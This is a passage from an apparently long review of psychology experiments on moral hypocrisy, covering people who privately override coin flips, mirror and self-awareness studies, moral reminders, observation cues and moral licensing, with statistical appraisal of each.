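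In another version, the child started with one eraser and the absent child with two, hidden in envelopes. While the experimenter was out of the room, an assistant secretly gave the child a second one. The experimenter still believed that the child was one short, so taking the extra eraser would appear to make the numbers equal but would put the child ahead. Only 5 of 20 children threw the extra eraser away. When the absent child got the secret eraser and would have benefited from the extra one, 12 of 20 threw it away.

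The assistant's secrecy might have put the children in a sneaky mood, so the second experiment left it out. The erasers went inside the envelopes, where the experimenter might have lost count of them. The share of children who threw the extra eraser away fell from 85% to 45%. The share was 80% when the recipients were two other children, so the participants had not forgotten the numbers.

These results are good evidence that a child's fairness depends partly on who knows about it, but weaker evidence that the children behind the screen in Treviso had planned to lie. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that those children may have meant to obey the coin and changed their minds once they were alone. They think this is unlikely because all the children in the eraser experiments had the same time to think and still took advantage of the cover. But a child who is asked about an extra eraser makes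 one decision, while a child with a coin makes two and could change their mind in between.

Lönnqvist and colleagues looked for planned pretence in adults by measuring their values, using Shalom Schwartz's theory. In this theory, people who value conformity want to meet social expectations and avoid upsetting others, and people who value universalism care about everyone's welfare. In Study 1, the dictators who used the coin to hide their selfishness tended to value conformity. So did the participants in Study 2 who behaved differently when a choice affected their payoffs than when it had no consequences. Universalism was associated with moral integrity in Studies 1 and 3.

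The researchers argue that conformity suggests a wish to look moral to other people, and so is evidence against self-deception. The inference is reasonable but indirect. Participants who value conformity might flip the coin because the experimenter seemed to want them to, without thinking much about their image. The studies were also small for linking personality to behaviour, with 256 people across all three.

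### Raising the cost with electric shocks

To examine the change of mind, Batson's group ran a variant in which one of the two tasks came with uncomfortable electric shocks, so anyone who left the decision to a coin risked being shocked.

The variant helps to separate the explanations because someone who only wants to look fair has no reason to mind the shocks. They can flip the coin in private, ignore the result and assign the shocks to the other person, just as they would have kept the raffle ticket. If people become less willing to use a fair procedure as it becomes more dangerous, at least some of them must have taken it seriously. *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* reports that Batson's group found evidence of both overpowered integrity and hypocrisy.

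Batson, Ahmad and Tsang (2002), in *Four Motives for Community Involvement*, fit this into a general account of motives. They treat a motive as a current state rather than a lasting trait, so it can change quickly with the situation. They consider the desire to uphold a principle for its own sake a real motive, but one that "often seems weak" and is vulnerable to rationalisation. A person may therefore hold a principle sincerely and still find a reason why it doesn't apply this time. On this view, a selfish choice doesn't show that the person's earlier commitment was fake.

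The shock variant may have changed participants' views of what is right rather than overpowered their integrity. Many people think it is acceptable to protect oneself from pain at a stranger's expense, but not to gain a raffle ticket that way. A participant who openly takes the safe task may have concluded that fairness does not require them to risk being hurt.

### Two binding coins, two opposite results

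Two teams have tested whether people will accept a binding coin, and they got nearly opposite results.

In Lönnqvist's Study 3, only 4 of 32 dictators (12.5%) chose the binding coin. In Study 1, where the coin was private, 26 of 64 (about 41%) flipped it. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. If the two groups were otherwise similar, roughly seven in ten of those who flipped the private coin did so only because they could ignore it. This result led the team to doubt self-deception.

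In Lin and Miller's Study 2, by contrast, 495 of 804 people chose to let an automated randomiser decide, after the researchers had told them that its decision would be final. Stephanie Lin describes the experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *We All Want to Be Good*. Only the better task came with a chance at a $10 bonus. In all, 62% of people accepted the risk of losing that chance, which suggests that most of them did not plan to cheat.

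Chance does not explain the disagreement. Lönnqvist's experiment had 32 dictators, so its result is compatible with about 4% to 29% of people accepting a binding coin. The range from Lin and Miller's sample is 58% to 65%. The experiments must have differed in the situations people faced or in the people who took part.

One likely difference is that Lin and Miller reminded participants, just before they chose, that people consider a coin toss the fairest method. Such a reminder probably makes it more embarrassing, and perhaps more uncomfortable in private, to take the better task outright. The stakes also differed, since people who lost the randomiser's draw missed only a possible bonus, while Lönnqvist's dictators stood to lose a share of money that was already available. People may be more willing to gamble with something they don't yet have.

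The setting may matter as well. Dividing money in an economics experiment leads people to think about payoffs, and taking the larger share may seem like a sensible way to play. Assigning a pleasant or unpleasant task feels more like a work situation, where people expect to take turns or draw lots.

Accepting a binding coin flip doesn't prove integrity either, because someone who only wants to look fair can accept it too, and half the time they will also get the better task. Lin and Miller's Study 1 helps show how attractive that outcome is. Participants rated, on a 7-point scale, how happy each of four ways of assigning the tasks would make them. Winning the better task through a coin toss scored 5.91, taking it outright scored 5.24, and losing it through a toss scored 3.58.

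With a binding coin, people win half the time and lose half the time, so the average is

(5.91 + 3.58) / 2 ≈ 4.75,

which is less than the 5.24 for simply taking the task. Judged by these ratings alone, people who want to feel as good as possible should refuse a binding coin. The 62% who accepted one either cared about fairness beyond how happy it would make them, or were people who would feel much worse than average about taking the task outright. Both possibilities are hard to square with a population of planned pretenders.

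An optional coin is more attractive than a binding one. If a loser can override it and feels *x* afterwards, the average is (5.91 + *x*) / 2, which is higher than the 5.24 for not flipping as long as *x* is above 4.57. So flipping is worthwhile even if overriding the coin feels somewhat worse than never having flipped. This is close to Lin and Miller's claim that people flip in the hope of serving their own interests without self-reproach. Their theory explains the optional coin well, but the results with the binding coin suggest that many participants also had some plain concern for fairness.

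The two teams' results can be partly reconciled, since some of Lönnqvist's participants may also have changed their minds after losing the flip. If about three in ten of the 26 private flippers would have accepted a binding coin, that is around eight people, about four of whom should have lost. Yet none of the private flippers took the worse outcome. The numbers are tiny and come from different participants, but they are what one would expect if a few sincere flippers overrode the coin along with those who never meant to follow it.

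The disagreement matters for anyone who hopes to keep a principal honest about the rules of an AI system. People who plan from the start only to appear fair would refuse to bind themselves to a fair rule before they know whom it favours. But people who change their minds later might agree to one, and the commitment would then stop them from going back on it.

### What people do after they lose

Lin and Miller's last two studies concern what happens after someone loses the toss. In Study 3, people judged it more justifiable to ignore the toss and take the pleasant task if flipping had been optional than if it had been mandatory. Lin's explanation is that only those who flipped voluntarily can argue that they could have taken the better task from the start. This defence is weak in one way, because they chose to use the coin and then went back on that choice. But it is partly true, and they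 can use it as soon as they lose.

In Study 4, participants could click one button to use a randomiser or another to skip it and assign themselves the better task. About 54% chose the randomiser. Most of those who lost went on to assign the tasks, supposedly according to the result. About half of them gave the better task to the other person, and the other half kept it for themselves.

Some losers went back and un-clicked the randomiser, as if they had never used it, and then gave themselves the better task directly. Winners were much less likely to do this, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Because these losers also overrode the randomiser, the true override rate in this study must have been above one half, higher than in the large studies with ordinary coins.

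Un-clicking is the best single piece of evidence for a change of mind. People who had used the randomiser to look fair would have lost that appearance by un-clicking, because they now seemed to have taken the task without trying to be fair. The un-clickers look more like people who wanted to be able to say that they had never agreed to the draw. May distinguishes between people who find reasons for a choice they have already made and people who persuade themselves before acting. The un-clickers seem to belong to the second group, since they undid their commitment to the draw before taking the task.

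A determined sceptic could still explain un-clicking as part of a planned pretence. Participants who had meant to lie about the result might have realised that the computer had recorded it, and decided that being openly selfish was safer than being caught. Others may have seen from the start that they could undo a click, and used the randomiser to see the result without being bound by it. Neither explanation applies to everyone. Participants who lost and kept the task without un-clicking are no easier to classify than the flippers in Batson's laboratory, because they may have planned to cheat or decided to on the spot.

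*Hypocrites Or Maligned Cooperative Participants?*, a critique of Batson's studies, comes close to Sie's doubt that there was anything to excuse. It argues that Batson's group created a conflict between two moral norms, overlooked it, and so mistook moral behaviour for egoism. A cooperative participant might think she is entitled to the good task, flip the coin because the experimenter called that fairest, lose, and go back to the norm she would have followed if the experimenter had said nothing.

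On that reading, "I could have taken it anyway" would be an accurate report of what the person believed all along. The reading fits Lin and Miller's Study 3 rather well. It is less convincing for the dictators in Lönnqvist's Study 1, who were equally entitled to take the money and could have done so without a coin. By flipping it and then never accepting a loss, they gave the experimenter a false account of how they had decided, and believing that one deserves the better outcome does not justify that.

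## Mirrors and stated standards

Batson thinks people who ignore the result of a coin flip keep a good opinion of themselves by not comparing what they did with what they believe is right. If he is correct, anything that makes them compare the two should make them fairer. In 1999 his group tested this by putting some participants in front of a mirror.

### Why a mirror might matter

The idea came from the psychologists Shelley Duval and Robert Wicklund, who set out a theory of objective self-awareness in 1972. When people's attention turns to themselves, for instance because they can see their face or hear a recording of their voice, they tend to compare themselves with their standards. Falling short is unpleasant, so they try to close the gap. They can change their behavior or change the standard to fit it. They can also stop thinking about themselves, which is harder in front of a mirror.

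Even young children seem able to make this comparison. Ross et al. (2011) argue that by the age of three, children recognise themselves in mirrors and feel good or bad depending on whether they think they have met a standard. They also describe a 1979 study by Beaman and colleagues in which homeowners secretly watched trick-or-treaters. The children broke the rule about how many sweets to take less often when they could see themselves in a mirror. Diener and Wallbom found a similar effect in adults in 1976, when self-aware participants cheated significantly less on a test.

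But a mirror doesn't determine which standard people apply. Vallacher and Solodky (1979), in *Objective self-awareness, standards of evaluation, and moral behavior*, gave people mostly unsolvable puzzles, so they could succeed only by cheating, apparently with no risk of detection. Some participants believed success depended on ability, others on luck. Half worked in front of a mirror while listening to their own recorded voice, and the rest heard someone else's voice and had no mirror. People cheated more when success was supposed to show ability, and this difference was larger among those with the mirror. Vallacher and Solodky discussed the result as a choice between standards, since a self-aware person may care about being competent as well as honest.

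### A fair split among ten people

In Study 2 of their 1999 paper, Batson's group gave participants the task-assignment dilemma with a coin and a salient standard. Some participants faced a mirror while they decided, and for the others the mirror faced away. The researchers disguised the mirror's purpose with a sign asking people not to touch it because it belonged to another study.

According to Defever, only 23 participants flipped the coin, ten of them facing the mirror. Without the mirror, 11 of 13 flippers (about 85%) took the positive task. With the mirror, five of ten did. This was the only time in the Batson group's coin experiments that flippers divided the tasks as a fair coin would. Of the people who faced the mirror and didn't flip, 62% took the positive task.

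The ten people who flipped the coin in the mirror condition also rated the morality of what they had done at 8.80 out of 9 on average. If that mean covers all ten, their ratings totaled 88 out of 90, so none was below 7. People known to have overridden the coin in other studies averaged between 5 and 6. The high ratings therefore suggest, independently of the even split, that few of the five who took the positive task had cheated. This evidence would be weaker if the mirror led cheaters to decide that cheating was acceptable.

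Batson concluded that people facing a mirror had to be fair to look fair to themselves. The samples are too small to support this strongly. If the mirror had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear by chance about one time in eleven. The override rate among the mirror flippers is 0%, but with ten flippers the 95% range extends to 63%. If 40% of people who lose the flip override it, as in the larger studies with ordinary coins, then five or fewer people in a group of ten would get the positive task about 15% of the time, even without a mirror.

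### What happened when nobody mentioned fairness

In Study 3, Batson and colleagues varied whether participants heard a fairness standard before they chose. Without one, the mirror no longer made participants fairer. The researchers concluded that the mirror instead brought people's standards closer to their behaviour, and that people therefore acted less morally.

The evidence for a change of standards is what participants later said was the most moral way to assign the tasks. Sie reports the answers of the 14 people who faced the mirror without hearing the standard. Four said the moral thing was to take the positive task oneself, five said there was no morally right way to assign the tasks, three said one should use a random method, and three said one should give the positive task to the other person. Those figures add up to 15, so either at least one of them is wrong or one person gave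 two answers.

The error matters little for the general pattern, because whichever figure is wrong, at least eight of the 14 said either that taking the better task was right or that the question had no right answer. Three or four people approved of taking it, compared with one of the 20 women in Batson's first study and two of Defever's 161 participants. These comparisons are rough, because Defever's participants had heard the standard and the women in the first study had neither a coin nor a mirror.

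Batson's group treated this as another kind of hypocrisy. In their view, people who can't avoid looking at what they are doing, and who haven't just heard a moral standard, choose a standard that makes their behaviour acceptable. They still get the raffle ticket, without having to deceive themselves about the coin.

Sie's argument about the bracelet suggests a different explanation. If people don't ordinarily think they owe a stranger an equal chance at a piece of luck, then participants who hadn't heard about equal chances may have said what they believed. The mirror might even have helped them notice that belief.

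Choosing between these readings would require knowing what the participants thought before they decided. Asking them would not work, because the question would bring a standard to mind. A researcher could instead put a separate group in front of a mirror, describe the dilemma without giving them anything to gain, and ask what would be most moral. If that group also saw nothing wrong with taking the better task, Sie's reading would be more plausible. If they recommended flipping the coin, the raffle ticket would seem to have changed the other participants' minds.

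### Defever's larger test

Defever's thesis, which appeared 17 years later, was a much larger test of the mirror, with a different theory of why it should work. Mirrors are recent inventions, so he doubted that people had evolved a special response to their own reflection. He thought participants in 1999 might have reacted to the face in the mirror as if someone else were watching them. People who feel watched should expect a greater risk of punishment for selfishness, and more mirrors should strengthen that feeling.

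He recruited 198 students at Michigan State University and analysed 161. Of the 37 he excluded, 13 had failed a manipulation check, five had equipment problems and 19 had not answered everything. He told every student the fairness standard, and each decided alone in a soundproofed booth while a video system recorded the coin. The booth contained one large mirror and 12 tall door mirrors around the sides. All the mirrors faced away from the student in one condition, only the large one faced the student in another, and all of them did in the third. The large mirror carried the same sign as in 1999.

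| Study and condition | Flippers | Took the positive task | Override rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Study 2, no mirror | 13 | 11 (85%) | 69% | 9–96% |
| 1999 Study 2, mirror | 10 | 5 (50%) | 0% | 0–63% |
| Defever, no mirror | 28 | 19 (68%) | 36% | 0–68% |
| Defever, one mirror | 33 | 24 (73%) | 45% | 9–73% |
| Defever, many mirrors | 20 | 14 (70%) | 40% | 0–76% |

Mirrors made no detectable difference to how fairly people used the coin. In Defever's two mirror conditions together, 38 of 53 flippers took the positive task. Honest flipping would produce at least that many wins only about once in 900 tries, so some people almost certainly cheated in front of a mirror.

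The mirrors also had no consistent effect on whether students flipped the coin. Of those with no mirror, 51% flipped it, compared with 65% of those with one mirror and 36% of those with many. The three rates differed significantly, but neither mirror group differed significantly from the group with no mirror. Defever had predicted that students surrounded by mirrors would flip most often, but they flipped least often. Perhaps sitting among 13 mirrors was so odd that they wanted to finish quickly, but the thesis has no evidence on that.

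Among students who didn't flip the coin, 22 of 27 took the positive task with no mirror, 12 of 18 with one mirror and 29 of 35 with many. The proportion was lower with one mirror, as it was for non-flippers in 1999, but the one-mirror group is too small for the difference to mean much.

The video also offers a rare check on the formula for estimating unseen cheating. It showed that 16 students lost the flip and took the positive task anyway. Since 24 of the 81 flippers gave that task away, at most 40 (16 + 24) lost the flip, so at least 40% of the losers overrode the coin. The formula, which uses only the 57 flippers who got the positive task, gives 41%.

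The mirrors had no significant effect on students' ratings of how moral their choice was. Flippers' average ratings rose with the number of mirrors, from 6.57 to 7.15 to 7.55, but none came near the 8.80 of 1999. Among students who took the positive task, again only the honest winners rated themselves clearly higher.

The 16 overriders' views on morality bear on Study 3. Thirteen named either an even-handed method or giving the other person the positive task as the most moral choice, and the other three said the decision was not morally relevant. They had broken the standard without adopting a different one. Defever warns that students may have guessed from the presence of the coin which answer he expected.

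### Weighing the two studies

The 1999 experiment had the more striking result, but only ten of its participants flipped the coin in front of a mirror, compared with 53 in Defever's study. Defever could also see the coin. However, his study is an unpublished master's thesis that has not been through a journal's peer review, and he assigned students to conditions in a repeating sequence instead of at random. That could matter if someone knew which condition came next, though it is hard to see how it would have hidden a large effect.

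His test is not sensitive enough to show that mirrors have no effect. The difference between his mirror flippers and the others is compatible with a mirror effect anywhere from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 25 in the share taking the positive task, but not with the 35-point fall seen in 1999.

The two studies also don't contradict each other as much as they seem to, because five in ten could occur by chance in Defever's population. In the two studies combined, 43 of 63 flippers (68%) took the positive task in front of a mirror, and 30 of 41 (73%) did so without one. With samples this size, a five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

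Defever considered whether his mirrors had failed to make students feel observed, or whether students had seen too little risk of punishment to care. Those explanations matter mainly for his own theory of how mirrors work. If mirrors make people examine themselves, as Batson thought, they should not need an audience or a penalty. Defever also cites limited evidence that mirrors don't make people self-aware in every setting. That would explain his result without contradicting Batson's theory, but anyone using a mirror could not know in advance whether it would work.

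If the mirror works only by making people feel watched, people facing it should be at least as fair as people who aren't, whether or not an experimenter has mentioned fairness. If the 1999 participants in Study 3 really did act less morally in front of the mirror when nobody had stated a standard, self-examination is the better explanation. But this argument depends on a result from small groups, and Defever's experiment could not test that result because he stated the standard to everyone.

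### Other tests of seeing oneself

*Employee's lying behavior and the role of self-awareness* reports an experiment with a simpler temptation, involving 165 employees in Dijon, France, who were also taking business courses. Each rolled a die under a cup in a private cubicle, with or without a mirror, and reported the number for a payment of one to six euros. The mirror did not reduce lying, nor did it make participants more willing to confess in an anonymous questionnaire afterward.

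The study could have missed a moderate effect. Honest reports would average 3.5, and if everyone lied as much as possible the average would be 6. If the employees took about a quarter of the possible gain, as people do across experiments of this kind, the average would be about 4.1. A mirror that halved the lying would lower that average by only 0.3, and the averages of two groups of about 80 people can differ by 0.5 by chance. The procedure also doesn't seem to have included a reminder about honesty before the roll, and Batson's Study 3 suggests that a mirror would have little effect without one.

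Seeing oneself had a clearer effect when the choice was whether to hurt someone. Falk (2017), in *Facing Yourself*, offered people money for giving another participant a painful electric shock. Those who saw live video of their own face on the decision screen were significantly less likely to accept than those who saw a neutral video or none. They may have thought of the moral standard without being reminded, because the duty not to hurt a stranger for money is much more obvious than the duty to give someone an equal chance at a raffle ticket.

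In *I Came, I Saw, I Helped*, Lewis, Elmore and colleagues (2021) also found that people were more helpful after a procedure that made them self-aware, in a design meant to reduce the pressure to please the experimenter. This conference abstract is about helping and provides no direct evidence about people who have lost a private coin flip.

### What self-awareness and stated standards can still do

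Stating a standard does not by itself make people keep to it, as the many overriders in Defever's experiment show, but it may have more influence on what people say was right. Defever's overriders mostly still endorsed fair methods, while the mirror participants in Study 3, who had heard no standard, often approved of taking the better task or said that nothing about it was right or wrong. The difference might disappear in a larger experiment, and some of it could come from participants politely agreeing with the experimenter. If it is real, a stated standard is still useful, because other people can more easily point out that a rule was broken than that its author quietly revised it. A principal who specifies how an AI system should divide work or money would then do better to write down what she thinks is fair before she knows which division favours her.

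The case for mirrors is weaker. Self-awareness plausibly makes people keep a standard they already accept and have in mind, and Falk's experiment gives some support for this when the standard is not to hurt anyone. For the private coin, the only positive evidence comes from the ten people who flipped in front of Batson's mirror. If a mirror halved an override rate of 40%, a study would need about 350 flippers per condition to have a good chance of detecting the effect, or about 700 participants per condition if half of them chose to flip. Testing Study 3 as well would double the number of conditions.

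## Reminders, observers and other attempts to change behaviour

Besides mirrors, researchers have tried reminders, observers, empathy exercises and changes of mood to make people fairer. Several of these led more people to choose a fair procedure, but there is much less evidence that they led people to follow its result.

### Moral reminders

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published the best-known test of a moral reminder in 2008. They thought people cheat only as far as they can while still seeing themselves as honest, so they expected a reminder of morality to reduce cheating. They asked 229 people to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then searched 20 grids of numbers for pairs adding up to exactly 10. Two people chosen at random would get $10 for each grid they reported solving. Half of the participants kept their answer sheets,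 so nobody could check their reports.

Among the people who could cheat, those who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had listed commandments claimed 2.77. People who handed in their sheets solved about 3.1, whichever list they had written. The reminder seemed to stop the cheating completely, but this conclusion came from only 106 people who could cheat.

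Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment with 5,786 people in 25 laboratories, using materials approved by the original researchers. The main analysis covered 4,674 people in 19 laboratories. Those who had listed commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than those who had listed books, with a 95% interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. The original study found a difference of 1.45 fewer, far outside that range. The results varied no more between laboratories than expected by chance, and the reminder did not work significantly better in the more religious samples.

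People in the replication also cheated very little, so even a reminder that stopped all cheating would have made only a tiny difference. Those who had listed books and could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who had listed books and couldn't, compared with 1.16 more in 2008. The study is therefore strong evidence that the 2008 result doesn't hold up, but weaker evidence about reminders when many people cheat, as they do after losing a private coin flip.

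Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke (2024), in *No influence of simple moral awareness cues on cheating behaviour*, came closer to that situation. They asked 551 online workers to flip a coin 20 times and report the results. Each head earned the participant a ticket in a $50 lottery, and each tail earned one for UNICEF's work with malnourished children. One group saw no cue. The others read one of four sentences before they began:

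- an instruction to be aware of the moral aspects of reporting heads or tails;
- a request to imagine winning $50, and 100 suffering children whom that money could feed;
- a request to imagine the joy of 100 children receiving food;
- a request to imagine 100 children watching them flip and report.

Participants in every group claimed too many heads. Across the study they averaged about 11.8 out of 20, so they took roughly 18% of what they could have gained by lying. None of the four cues significantly changed the number of heads they claimed.

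This null result doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because the study could reliably detect only a cue that stopped nearly all the cheating. Huynh's team planned for enough participants to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. Judging from the uncertainty in their estimates, that is about two heads, and people claimed only about two heads too many without a cue. Estimated cheating was slightly lower with each of the four cues, and the largest drop, about 0.7 heads, was with the plain instruction to think about morality. That could be chance, or a real reduction of about a third that the study was too small to confirm.

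Huynh and colleagues describe similar failures elsewhere. In one online experiment, having participants unscramble sentences containing ethical words before they had a chance to cheat did not reduce cheating. A sign telling newspaper buyers that most readers paid did not increase payment at an unattended stand. Promises of honesty have had mixed results. In two studies, signing one before a task worked no better than signing it afterwards, but in another, an oath reduced lying about dice rolls.

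Reviews of moral messages on all kinds of behaviour are more encouraging. *Forced to face the truth* (Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, 2026) combined more than 400 studies and found an average benefit of 0.24 standard deviations. Messages about the consequences of an action did particularly well. Messages about what people ought to do were more likely to backfire. Of all the studies, 12% found a significant effect in the wrong direction. Chance would produce about 2.5% if the messages had no effect, so some of them probably make people behave worse.

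The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026) describes another meta-analysis, by Sylvia Xu and four colleagues, which also found a small benefit. Xu's team found no condition under which the average effect was negative, and consider moral appeals unlikely to backfire. Both findings can be true, because a type of message can help on average and still do harm in some studies. Appeals worked better when they mentioned what most other people do or stressed the harm of not complying, and worse when the wording was pushy.

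These averages include behaviours such as recycling and vaccination, where people may act differently once they have been told why it matters, but a participant who has just lost a coin flip already knows what the coin was for. The fairness standard in Batson's instructions is also a message about what people ought to do. Frohly's team found that such messages were more likely to backfire, though this one did not visibly do so in the coin experiments.

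### Being seen

Batson's group ran a variant in which participants knew that the other person would learn how they had assigned the tasks. More of them flipped the coin, but the flippers still got the positive task more often than chance would predict. One would expect this if they wanted to look fair, because the other person would learn that a coin had decided but not how it had landed. Flipping therefore improved a participant's reputation whether or not she obeyed the result.

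Participants responded to being observed, but only in the part of their behaviour that the other person would learn about, so the result doesn't show that observation is ineffective. An observer who could see the coin land would presumably have a much greater effect.

Other researchers have tested whether people behave better when they merely feel watched. In *Cues of being watched enhance cooperation in a real-world setting* (2006), Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts put pictures above the box where university staff paid for their coffee and tea. Staff paid nearly three times as much in weeks when the picture showed eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers.

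Later evidence is mixed. Two meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues (2017) found that images of watching eyes do not reliably make people more generous. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) pooled 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour and found that such images reduced it by about a third. Overriding a coin flip is both ungenerous and dishonest, so it isn't clear which finding applies. Huynh's instruction to imagine 100 children watching had no detectable effect, but an imagined audience may be a weaker cue than a picture, and the experiment was too small to rule out a reduction of a third.

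### Taking the other person's perspective

Many moral traditions recommend imagining yourself in someone else's position. *As you would have them do unto you* (Batson, Lishner and colleagues, 2003) tested whether doing this makes people fairer. It also tested a different exercise, imagining how the other person felt.

In their first experiment, participants had to divide two tasks, one clearly better than the other, between themselves and another person. Imagining themselves in the other's place did little to make their decisions fairer. Imagining the other's feelings led more of them to give the other person the better task outright, apparently because they felt more empathy and wanted the other person to have it. This is generosity, which is not quite the same as fairness, and the added empathy did not make participants more honest when they flipped a coin.

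In the second experiment, participants started with an assignment that gave them a large benefit and the other person nothing. They could keep it or change it so that both got a moderate benefit. Here, imagining themselves in the other's place did significantly increase moral action.

The results probably differed because of what participants could learn from the exercise. When only one person can have the good task, imagining being the other person shows participants that the other person wants it too, which they already knew, and doesn't help settle who should get it. When one person has everything and an even split is available, imagining being the one with nothing makes the unfairness obvious, and participants who correct it still keep something. The second choice may simply have been easier to make fairly.

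In *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts putting yourself in another's place with extending the concern you already feel for people close to you to those further away, an approach he traces to the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. Batson's first experiment gives some support to the second approach over the first. However, both 2003 experiments came from one group of researchers, and Batson wrote in 2008 that the effects of perspective taking appeared limited.

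### Telling people how common hypocrisy is

The conference version of the paper by Lönnqvist and colleagues included a fourth study, in which the researchers reported that hypocrisy declined when people were collectively aware of how common it was in a given situation. The published paper omits this study. The difference between the two versions' participant numbers suggests that it had about 64 people.

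The idea is plausible because a private coin flip protects someone's reputation only while other people believe that flippers obey the coin. Once everybody knows that flippers nearly always "win", flipping no longer looks fair, and people have less reason to do it.

But less hypocrisy does not necessarily mean fairer outcomes, because awareness might lead dictators to skip the coin and openly take the larger share. Telling people that cheating is common could also make it seem normal, and so more acceptable. The summary of the fourth study gives no figures for how much the other players received, so it is not enough to judge whether the method makes outcomes fairer. The study had about 64 participants, perhaps half of whom heard how common hypocrisy was, so even a good result would need repeating.

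### Thinking hard, mental tiredness and bad moods

If people need to think to excuse themselves, keeping their minds busy should make them more honest about what they have done. Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tested this in *The Duality of Virtue* (2008). Some participants gave themselves the better of two tasks and rated how fairly they had acted, while others rated a stranger who had done the same. Participants rated themselves as fairer than others rated the stranger, but this difference disappeared when they had to hold a string of digits in memory while giving their ratings.

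The experiment shows that judging oneself leniently takes effort, though it is often taken to show that hypocrisy in general does. The participants had already taken the better task when the memory load began, so the experiment cannot show whether people act more fairly when their minds are busy.

The third study in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* tested this with 211 Chinese undergraduates and a computerised draw that everyone lost. Some remembered a string of seven mixed letters and numbers while they assigned the tasks. Others first did a tiring exercise, naming the colours of printed words while ignoring their meanings. The control group remembered something easy, such as seven identical digits. Half of each group had also looked at frightening or violent pictures to put them in a bad mood, and the rest had seen neutral ones. Of the 211 students, 157 chose the draw.

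| Condition | Neutral mood: overrode the draw | Bad mood: overrode the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Easy memory task | 12 of 25 (48%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Hard memory task | 3 of 28 (11%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Tiring exercise | 20 of 27 (74%) | 23 of 29 (79%) |

People in a neutral mood cheated much less after the hard memory task. They cheated more after the tiring exercise, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. About four in five people in a bad mood overrode the draw, regardless of what else they had done.

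The researchers think that people with busy minds can't make up excuses, that tired people lack the self-control to resist temptation, and that bad moods encourage the analytical thinking that excuses require. There are simpler explanations. Someone trying to remember a string like "f594jn8" may copy down the task number on the screen because that is easiest, and might follow an unfair default just as readily. Someone who has just looked at violent pictures may want the picture-matching game more than usual, because mathematics problems would be an unpleasant way to recover.

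The groups were small, and the results are extreme. Two earlier studies in the same paper asked participants to judge their own and other people's misdeeds. The memory load removed the double standard among participants in a neutral mood, as Valdesolo and DeSteno had found. But in the first of these studies, the memory-load group and the tired group differed by about three standard deviations, far more than psychologists usually find with such mild treatments. The researchers acknowledge that their samples were small for effects this large and recommend preregistered replications. The tiring exercise also relies on the theory that self-control runs down with use, and large replications across many laboratories have found that effect to be close to zero.

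In Dong's second study, which also rigged its draw, 88% of participants overrode the result, compared with 48% of the Chinese control group in a neutral mood. This 40-point gap between such similar procedures is unexplained, which is another reason to be cautious in interpreting a difference between two groups of about 25 people.

### Feeling morally superior

Dong and colleagues tested whether people who feel more moral than others behave better. In their first study, they asked some participants to recall a time when they had behaved better than someone else. In the second and third, participants took a bogus personality test and were told they were either more moral than most people or about average.

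In the third study, 51.2% of people told they were unusually moral either used the coin or gave the other person the shorter task outright, compared with 43.1% of those told they were average. But the flattery made no detectable difference to what people did after flipping. If the eight extra people in every hundred all flipped, and cheated as often as other flippers, only two or three of their partners would benefit.

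The flattery also barely changed how people rated their own morality. Those told they were superior rated it at 5.13 on a 7-point scale, and those told they were average rated it at 4.96. Both groups thought they were better than average, so it is hard to make people feel much more moral than they already do. With 242 flippers, the study could also have missed a moderate change in private cheating in either direction.

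Dong's team also measured how important being moral was to each participant's sense of self. In the studies with an ordinary coin, people who scored highly on this measure cheated no less than others after flipping. With the computerised draw, which might have recorded the result, they cheated less. People who value morality may therefore care partly about being seen to be moral. However, the team had not planned to compare the studies, and the participants came from different websites.

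### Does one good deed excuse the next bad one?

Moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, may explain why some participants flip a coin and then ignore the result. A participant who chooses to flip has already done something fair, and may feel that this entitles her to keep the better task.

*Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants to examine whether people license themselves mainly because they have proved their goodness to themselves or because they have proved it to others. If proving it to others is the main reason, licensing should depend on having an audience.

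Being observed seemed to increase moral licensing. The effect was 0.65 standard deviations when other people explicitly observed participants and 0.13 when nobody did. After the researchers corrected for publication bias, the estimates were 0.51 with an audience and about zero without one. This would explain why licensing often failed to appear in online replications, where participants are alone.

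The estimate for observed participants is less certain because it comes from only 11 results with 546 people, out of a total of 21,770. The corrected estimate could be anywhere from zero to 0.79. The experiments also differed in many ways besides whether participants were observed. The finding that licensing is weak in private is better supported, since most of the data came from unobserved participants.

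*Influences of past moral behavior* (2024), a meta-analysis of 217 results from 31,242 people, found reliable licensing only in studies that measured later bad behaviour, not in those that measured a failure to do good. Licensing is still a doubtful explanation of people privately overriding a coin flip. An override is bad behaviour, which fits the finding, but Rotella's results suggest that people have little use for moral credit in private. Licensing may be more relevant to a manager whose colleagues have watched her adopt a fair rule and who then openly asks them for an exception.

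### Which attempts deserve confidence

The table ranks the attempts by how well the evidence supports a change in behaviour, starting with the strongest.

| Attempt | Effect | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Moral messages in general | Small average improvement across hundreds of studies | Solid, but mostly not about private cheating |
| Making the choice of procedure visible, or flattering people's morality | More fair-looking choices, no clear drop in cheating after the flip | Fair support for a change in appearances only |
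| Imagining the other person's feelings | More people gave away the better task | Doubtful: one experiment |
| Putting people in a bad mood | More people overrode the draw | Doubtful: one study |
| Keeping the mind busy | Fewer overrides, but only in a neutral mood | Doubtful: 28 people in the key group |
| Announcing that hypocrisy is common | Less hypocrisy, with unknown effects on the other player | Doubtful: one small unpublished study |
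| One-sentence moral cues before a coin flip | No detectable change | Failed, though a modest effect remains possible |
| Recalling the Ten Commandments | No reduction in cheating in 25 laboratories | Failed |

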